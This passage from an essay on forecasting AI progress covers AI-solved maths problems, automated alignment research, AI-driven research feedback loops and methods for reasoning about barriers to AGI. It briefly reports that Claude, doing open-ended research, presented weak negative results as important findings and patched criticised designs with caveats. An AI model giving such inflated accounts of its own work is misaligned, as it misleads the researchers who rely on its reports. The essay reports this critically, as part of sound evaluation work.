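By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems on the list, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a regularly updated results page. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. At the historical rate for the conjectures on Wikipedia, about 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians would have resolved about 0.1 of the 68 in three months. The two sets of conjectures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is far too large for the choice of problems alone to explain.

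These results are some of the best evidence that a sudden increase in effort can overcome recognised obstacles, because Thomas Bloom chose the problems beforehand and Lean can check the proofs. They don't show how much of the gain came from more effort and how much from better models. The four other models made 272 attempts on the same budget without solving anything, so the quality of the system mattered. Epoch AI noted in September that companies have disclosed little about how many problems they tried or what they spent.

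### AI researchers with a score to improve

In AI research, too, the most impressive results have come from tasks with an automatic score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic ran with its own model, so the results are self-reported. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller language models, including deceiving people, agreeing with a user's mistakes and revealing private information.

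For each kind, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one AI chip and received a score. It then posted the result on a shared forum and tried again. The best-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a test that Claude had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then tested. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

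Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a direct comparison. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of so many scores also favours methods that were partly lucky. A fairer test would let both sides keep experimenting. Still, the result shows the value of running many trials when each one takes few resources and somebody has already built a good measure of success.

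The shared forum provides a little evidence about duplication. In an experiment on reducing excessive agreement, the five copies closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's results on the forum, and 17.1% when the team removed it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. Even with the forum, 98% of the methods for this problem relied on the same basic technique. Greater variety wasn't associated with better scores across the ten problems, but these were well-studied failures for which the usual techniques already worked.

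### AI researchers without one

Many barriers have no reliable score, and part of the work is deciding what to test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The model had six days for each question, with $3,000 to run it and extra money for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed its papers as they would a conference submission.

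Claude did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. It had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings. It abandoned its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised a study's design, Claude usually added a caveat instead of changing the design.

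More money wouldn't have helped much, because Claude spent less than half of the $3,000 budget in each case. It also finished with hours left, although its automated reviewers had never recommended accepting its work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Blind review wouldn't necessarily have been better, since Kirgis and colleagues note that two NeurIPS committees judging the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. But both rejections were clear enough that small biases probably don't explain them.

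The contrast with Anthropic's result suggests that forecasts should depend on what makes a barrier difficult. AI systems can already try hundreds of solutions for very little money once researchers have turned a barrier into a set of measurable tasks. But thousands of copies of these models might add little effective effort if the difficulty is choosing the right question or recognising that an approach has failed.

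### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI systems that help with AI research could create a feedback loop, in which better models do better research, which produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

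(return to research) × (research gain per point of ability) × (points of ability gained from efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Efficiency rises when a model needs less computing to reach a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort had both been tripling each year, so they set the return at 1. The number that converts efficiency gains into ability is about 6.5, so a 15% improvement in efficiency adds roughly one point of ability.

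The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that is one point better makes research about 15% more productive. That produces a further 15% improvement in efficiency, which adds another point, and so on. If the productivity gain is smaller, each round adds less than the one before.

Anthropic's employees reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Claude had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the threshold of 15%, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% a point over the same improvement.

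The conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining depends on how fast efficiency is estimated to improve. The threefold-a-year estimate covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of development. If that is right and effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% implied by Anthropic's self-reported figure. But OpenAI says the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems grew 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

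A loop can also start and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, the total would only halve. A shortage of computing for experiments could end an acceleration in a similar way. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1 and computing is fixed, the loop can't keep accelerating unless φ is above 1. But if φ were above 1, human researchers could have produced an acceleration without any help from AI, which the two economists consider fairly implausible.

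Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in areas where computers can check the results, such as programming and mathematics. AI systems might become excellent at making training cheaper but remain poor at finding a way for models to learn efficiently in new situations. Rapid progress in AI research could then leave barriers such as continual learning in place. But a system searching for better benchmark scores might also discover a learning method that overcomes one of these barriers.

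## How should forecasters use lists of barriers?

People often forecast AGI by listing what AI still can't do and estimating how long each item will take. Some of these lists and estimates are now old enough to check.

### What happened to an old list

In 2019 and early 2020, just before GPT-3 came out, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts, mostly in machine learning and computer science but also in fields such as neuroscience, psychology and philosophy. She asked about the biggest limitations of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) as a route to AI that matches an average adult at the mental skills needed for paid work. Cremer and Whittlestone's *Canaries in Technology Mines* defines 34 missing abilities based on the answers. We can see which of these barriers have lasted nearly seven years, but we can't grade the experts as forecasters because they didn't give dates.

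Here are nine of the 34, chosen because researchers have since published evidence about them.

| Missing ability in 2020 | Evidence by late 2026 | Overcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Language models write grammatical prose | Yes |
| Reading comprehension of long texts | High scores on tests of long passages | Yes, by test scores |
| Mathematical reasoning, including finding proofs | New proofs that computers have checked | Yes |
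| Common sense | Models beat the pronoun puzzles, partly through accidental clues | Disputed |
| Uncertainty estimation | Newer models decline to answer more often but still invent facts | Partly |
| Proposing and testing theories | Models work out the rules of unfamiliar games, but reviewers rejected their open-ended research | Partly |
| Learning from small amounts of data | Training takes trillions of tokens, but models learn some new games quickly | Partly |
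| Continual learning | The best system made about a quarter of the possible gain on one benchmark | No |
| Coping without clear rewards or quick feedback | Little evidence of success | No |

Researchers have overcome three of the nine barriers, and four are partly overcome or in dispute. This sample probably makes progress look faster than it was, because it favours abilities that are easy to test. The two that remain both involve learning from experience that a company can't easily replay, as we would expect from Patel's argument about replayable tasks.

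The optimists Cremer interviewed were most clearly right about grammar. Pessimists thought deep learning's trouble with grammar showed that it lacked some essential insight, while optimists thought ordinary deep learning would master grammar or that AI could do without it. GPT-3 was writing fluent English within months of the last interviews.

Mathematical reasoning is harder to judge. Scientific American reported on a test of research-level proofs in which models were especially good at finding obscure references and persistently trying familiar techniques. In one case, a model used a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had considered but found too tedious to pursue. These results meet the 2020 definition, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks mathematical reasoning requires inventing new techniques.

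Cremer and Whittlestone also looked for "canaries", abilities that would unlock several others. They suggested two. One was forming abstract, symbol-like representations, which they thought supported grammar and mathematics. The other was flexible memory, which they thought would help with continual learning. They drew the map of connections themselves and called it preliminary. Models later learned grammar and mathematics without anyone building a separate system for handling symbols. Either the networks developed suitable representations during training, or they didn't need them. Either way, a forecaster waiting for researchers to announce a breakthrough in handling symbols would have missed the progress.

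### Forecasts with dates

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so progress they had expected to take nearly four years took less than one. Steinhardt had thought their forecasts were surprisingly optimistic. In his follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he wrote that the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

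He had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from a team with a good record. The result was already around the 75th percentile of that team's forecast for 2026. One reader suggested everyone should have been less certain, because researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH and hadn't yet used the best ways of prompting them. A low score was therefore weak evidence that the problems were hard. The best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

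A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared subject experts with "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records, on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI scores on MATH, on MMLU, a set of exams, and on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

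At the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made another forecast that was too low. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

That result came from an earlier set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was probably too low, but the result doesn't clearly show five years of progress in a few weeks.

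Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 respondents, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares some of their median forecasts with the results and includes three of the forecasts from 2021.

| Measure | Forecast for | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
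| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the research group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over all programming and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. AI was also speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because the group's estimate for early 2025 had been too high. OpenAI's revenue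 was slightly higher than predicted.

The group's average was 65% when it gave each category equal weight, and 75% when it gave each prediction equal weight. A central run of its model forecast time horizons almost exactly, but the forecast in its published graph, which contained an error, was about 50% too fast.

By early 2026, some forecasts were again underestimating AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast of the time horizon on software tasks that already looked too cautious in early March.

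Forecasters shouldn't apply the same correction to every prediction, because the direction of the error has depended on both the problem and the forecaster. Progress has tended to come earlier than expected on self-contained problems with checkable answers, and later than expected on robust image classification and on speeding up AI research. Revenue is an exception to this pattern, since it measures real use and still grew faster than forecast. The professional forecasters of 2021 were far too pessimistic about mathematics, while the AI Futures Project, whose members expected AGI soon, was somewhat too optimistic about 2025.

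### From a benchmark to a real capability

Even an accurate forecast of a test score doesn't predict when AI will be useful for the work that the test represents. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, explained a method for estimating the remaining time, which they also used for that forecast:

1. **Choose a goal in the real world.** Lifland's was AI that makes algorithms improve about five times as fast, mostly by taking over the engineering in AI research.
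2. **Forecast the closest benchmark.** He used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks, and thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would saturate it by the end of 2025.
3. **List the gaps between the benchmark and the goal.** He named four. Real research involves longer tasks, slower or less clear feedback and larger bodies of code, and AI would also have to become much cheaper or faster than people.
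4. **Estimate how long each gap will take to close.** He started from the pace of progress in 2024, then adjusted for changes in computing and for the help that AI would give to research. He also allowed for gaps that he hadn't thought of.

Lifland concluded that AI could plausibly reach his goal by the end of 2028. The second step turned out to be ambiguous. A score of 1 on RE-Bench is the level of human experts, and by the end of 2025 the best score was 1.13, on five of the seven tasks. But Epoch AI estimated that the highest possible score was about 1.8, so people could disagree about whether AI had saturated the benchmark.

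The method's estimate also depends on whether the gaps close one after another or at the same time. Suppose four gaps would take 12, 9, 6 and 6 months to close. They would take 33 months in sequence but 12 months if closed at the same time. If the forecaster had missed a fifth gap that takes 18 months, the first estimate would rise to 51 months and the second to 18.

Lifland acknowledged that the last step required many judgement calls and that the data were limited. One critic, a programmer, thought the method was also biased towards early dates. Companies can train models to improve at an ability once researchers can measure it, but the gaps are the abilities that nobody has found a good way to measure, so those abilities will probably improve more slowly than benchmark scores did. The critic expected to lose a formal coding contest to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but thought the model couldn't do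 the critic's job unaided for even an hour, because it was bad at deciding what mattered in a messy situation and at asking for clarification when an instruction was unclear.

The critic is probably right about the direction of the bias, but an unmeasured ability can improve without visible signs. In a similar debate, one participant imagined that GPT-2 was four standard deviations below the average person at some skill, and that each major model since had narrowed the gap by one. The fourth model in the series would still be below average, so users might see no useful results despite steady progress.

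Another objection was that RE-Bench doesn't test whether AI can invent a new approach to AI. If AGI requires one, automating the engineering might not help much. Lifland replied that he was forecasting the overall speed of research, which could increase with or without a new approach. But he accepted that his method would be less reliable if most important progress came from new approaches, because steady gains on existing tasks would be a poor guide to future progress.

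### Forecasting the missing pieces one at a time

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named several abilities that AI systems lacked, including reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. He also said they couldn't invent scientific hypotheses, and asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. He still thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

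A sceptic found it hard to see how someone could name so many unsolved problems and still expect them to be solved so soon. Researchers had been publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning since the early 1990s, and companies were now spending most of their money on larger models instead of basic research. The sceptic suggested asking people to forecast each problem separately, and guessed that most would then expect AGI later.

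Forecasting each problem separately makes it easier to see which part of a forecast was wrong. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad six months after Hassabis listed reasoning as missing. Long-term memory and inventing important hypotheses are still largely unsolved, but his three-to-five-year forecast doesn't run out until January 2030.

The age of the problems is weaker evidence than the sceptic suggested, because few people worked on hierarchical planning in the 1990s and they had little computing power. Still, the sceptic's point about spending would be a good reason for a later forecast if companies weren't working on these problems.

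Breaking a forecast into parts can also introduce an error. Someone who gives each of six problems an 80% chance of being solved by 2030 might multiply the six figures and conclude that the chance of solving them all is only 26%. That is correct only if success on one problem has nothing to do with success on the others, but a better training method might help with several of them.

### Combining three barriers

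Suppose that AGI requires overcoming three barriers, each with a 30% chance of being overcome in any year. A single barrier has a 70% chance of remaining each year, so the chance that it is overcome within five years is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The chance that all three are overcome in that time depends on how they are related.

| Relationship between the barriers | Chance that all fall within five years | Years to at least a 50% chance |
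|---|---|---|
| One advance overcomes all three | 83% | 2 |
| Independent, and researchers work on them together | 58% | 5 |
| Researchers tackle them one after another | 16% | 9 |

The second figure is 0.83³. In the third case, at most one barrier can fall each year, so at least three of the five years must bring a success:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 16%

Two forecasters could therefore agree about which barriers matter and how hard each one is, but still disagree about whether AGI is likely within five years. They should discuss whether the barriers share a cause, and whether researchers can start on one before they have overcome another. For example, long-term memory and continual learning might have the same solution. But researchers may not be able to test whether a system can plan a six-month project until it can remember the first month.

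The 16% holds only if each barrier still has a 30% chance of falling per year when it is the only one researchers are working on. If everyone moved to the current barrier, the effort on it would triple. Without a parallelisation penalty, this would raise the annual chance to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and the five-year chance for the whole sequence to 78%. With a λ of 0.5, it would multiply the rate of progress by only √3, and the five-year chance would be 43%.

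### Barriers that nobody has listed

If a list of three barriers omits two that are equally hard, the chance that researchers overcome all five within five years is 0.83⁵, or 40%, compared with 58% for the three listed. If they have to tackle the five one at a time, the chance is only about 1 in 400, because they would need a success every year.

A forecaster can't know how many barriers the list omits, but she can allow for omissions. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the list is complete and a 50% chance that it omits two barriers, her estimate for barriers that researchers work on together is 49%, the average of 58% for a complete list and 40% for a list missing two.

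Old lists can help a forecaster decide how much weight to give to barriers that experts have missed. For example, computer-use agents tend to lose track of long jobs and to guess instead of asking. Cremer and Whittlestone's list includes two related items, flexible memory and breaking tasks into parts, but nothing that describes these problems exactly. The forecaster could check many current barriers against old lists to estimate how often experts miss something important.

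A forecaster could also estimate how many barriers are missing by comparing lists that experts make separately, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that two researchers each name six barriers and that three appear on both lists. The second researcher named half of the first one's barriers, so we might guess that the second list contains half of all barriers, making 12 in total. Together they named nine, so three would be missing. This is probably an underestimate, because researchers read the same papers and tend to overlook the same things. The method also can't count barriers that nobody will notice until AI systems improve.

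The opposite mistake is to count too many barriers. Cremer and Whittlestone warned that several of the 34 entries on their list might be the same problem under different names. Some may also be unnecessary. For example, the list includes conscious perception, and it isn't obvious that a system needs this to do useful work. A forecaster who treated all 34 as necessary and independent, and gave each a 30% chance per year of being overcome, would put the chance of overcoming them all within five years at about 1 in 500.

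### Making a forecast that can be checked

A 30% annual chance of overcoming a barrier means little unless the forecaster says how much effort she expects. She could first estimate the chance of success if cumulative effort grows tenfold, then estimate how long that growth will take. This separates uncertainty about the problem from uncertainty about funding. She should count only effort that could help overcome the barrier, which excludes a new data centre used entirely to answer customers' questions.

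She also has to say what would count as a solution. In January 2026 a Planned Obsolescence post predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new AI proofs, its author decided that the forecast had failed, then checked and found the result less clear. Such cases are common even when forecasters try to be precise. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 of its 69 graded forecasts as right, 23 as wrong and 13 as partly right. Its success rate is 48% if partly right forecasts count for nothing and 57% if each counts as half. For an AI barrier, it often makes sense to give separate probabilities for a high test score, reliable use at work and a general mechanism, because these may arrive years apart.

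To allow for bypass, forecasters should ask whether AI can reach the goal while a barrier remains. If one of the three barriers in the example turns out to be unnecessary, the five-year chance rises from 58% to 69%. Whether a barrier is necessary depends on the goal. For example, an AI system without continual learning might be able to automate most programming, but it couldn't match a person who learns a new job over several months.

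Finally, forecasters should decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives a verdict on each of the main predictions in an essay that forecast AGI by 2027, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. The AI Futures Project also published the results it would expect by the end of 2026 if progress matched *AI 2027*. These included AI making research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast, and systems completing 80% of software tasks that take a person about three working weeks. Cremer suggested that pessimists set tasks whose solution would make them more optimistic, and that optimists then try to solve those tasks with deep learning.

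The three-barrier example shows how much a few results can change a forecast. Suppose the forecaster thinks the annual chance is the same for all three barriers and is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Her average is still 30%, but the chance that all three fall within five years is now 49%. If none falls in the first year, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate of the annual chance to 16%. If one falls, her estimate rises to 34%, and if two fall, to 47%. If none falls in three years, it drops to about 10%.
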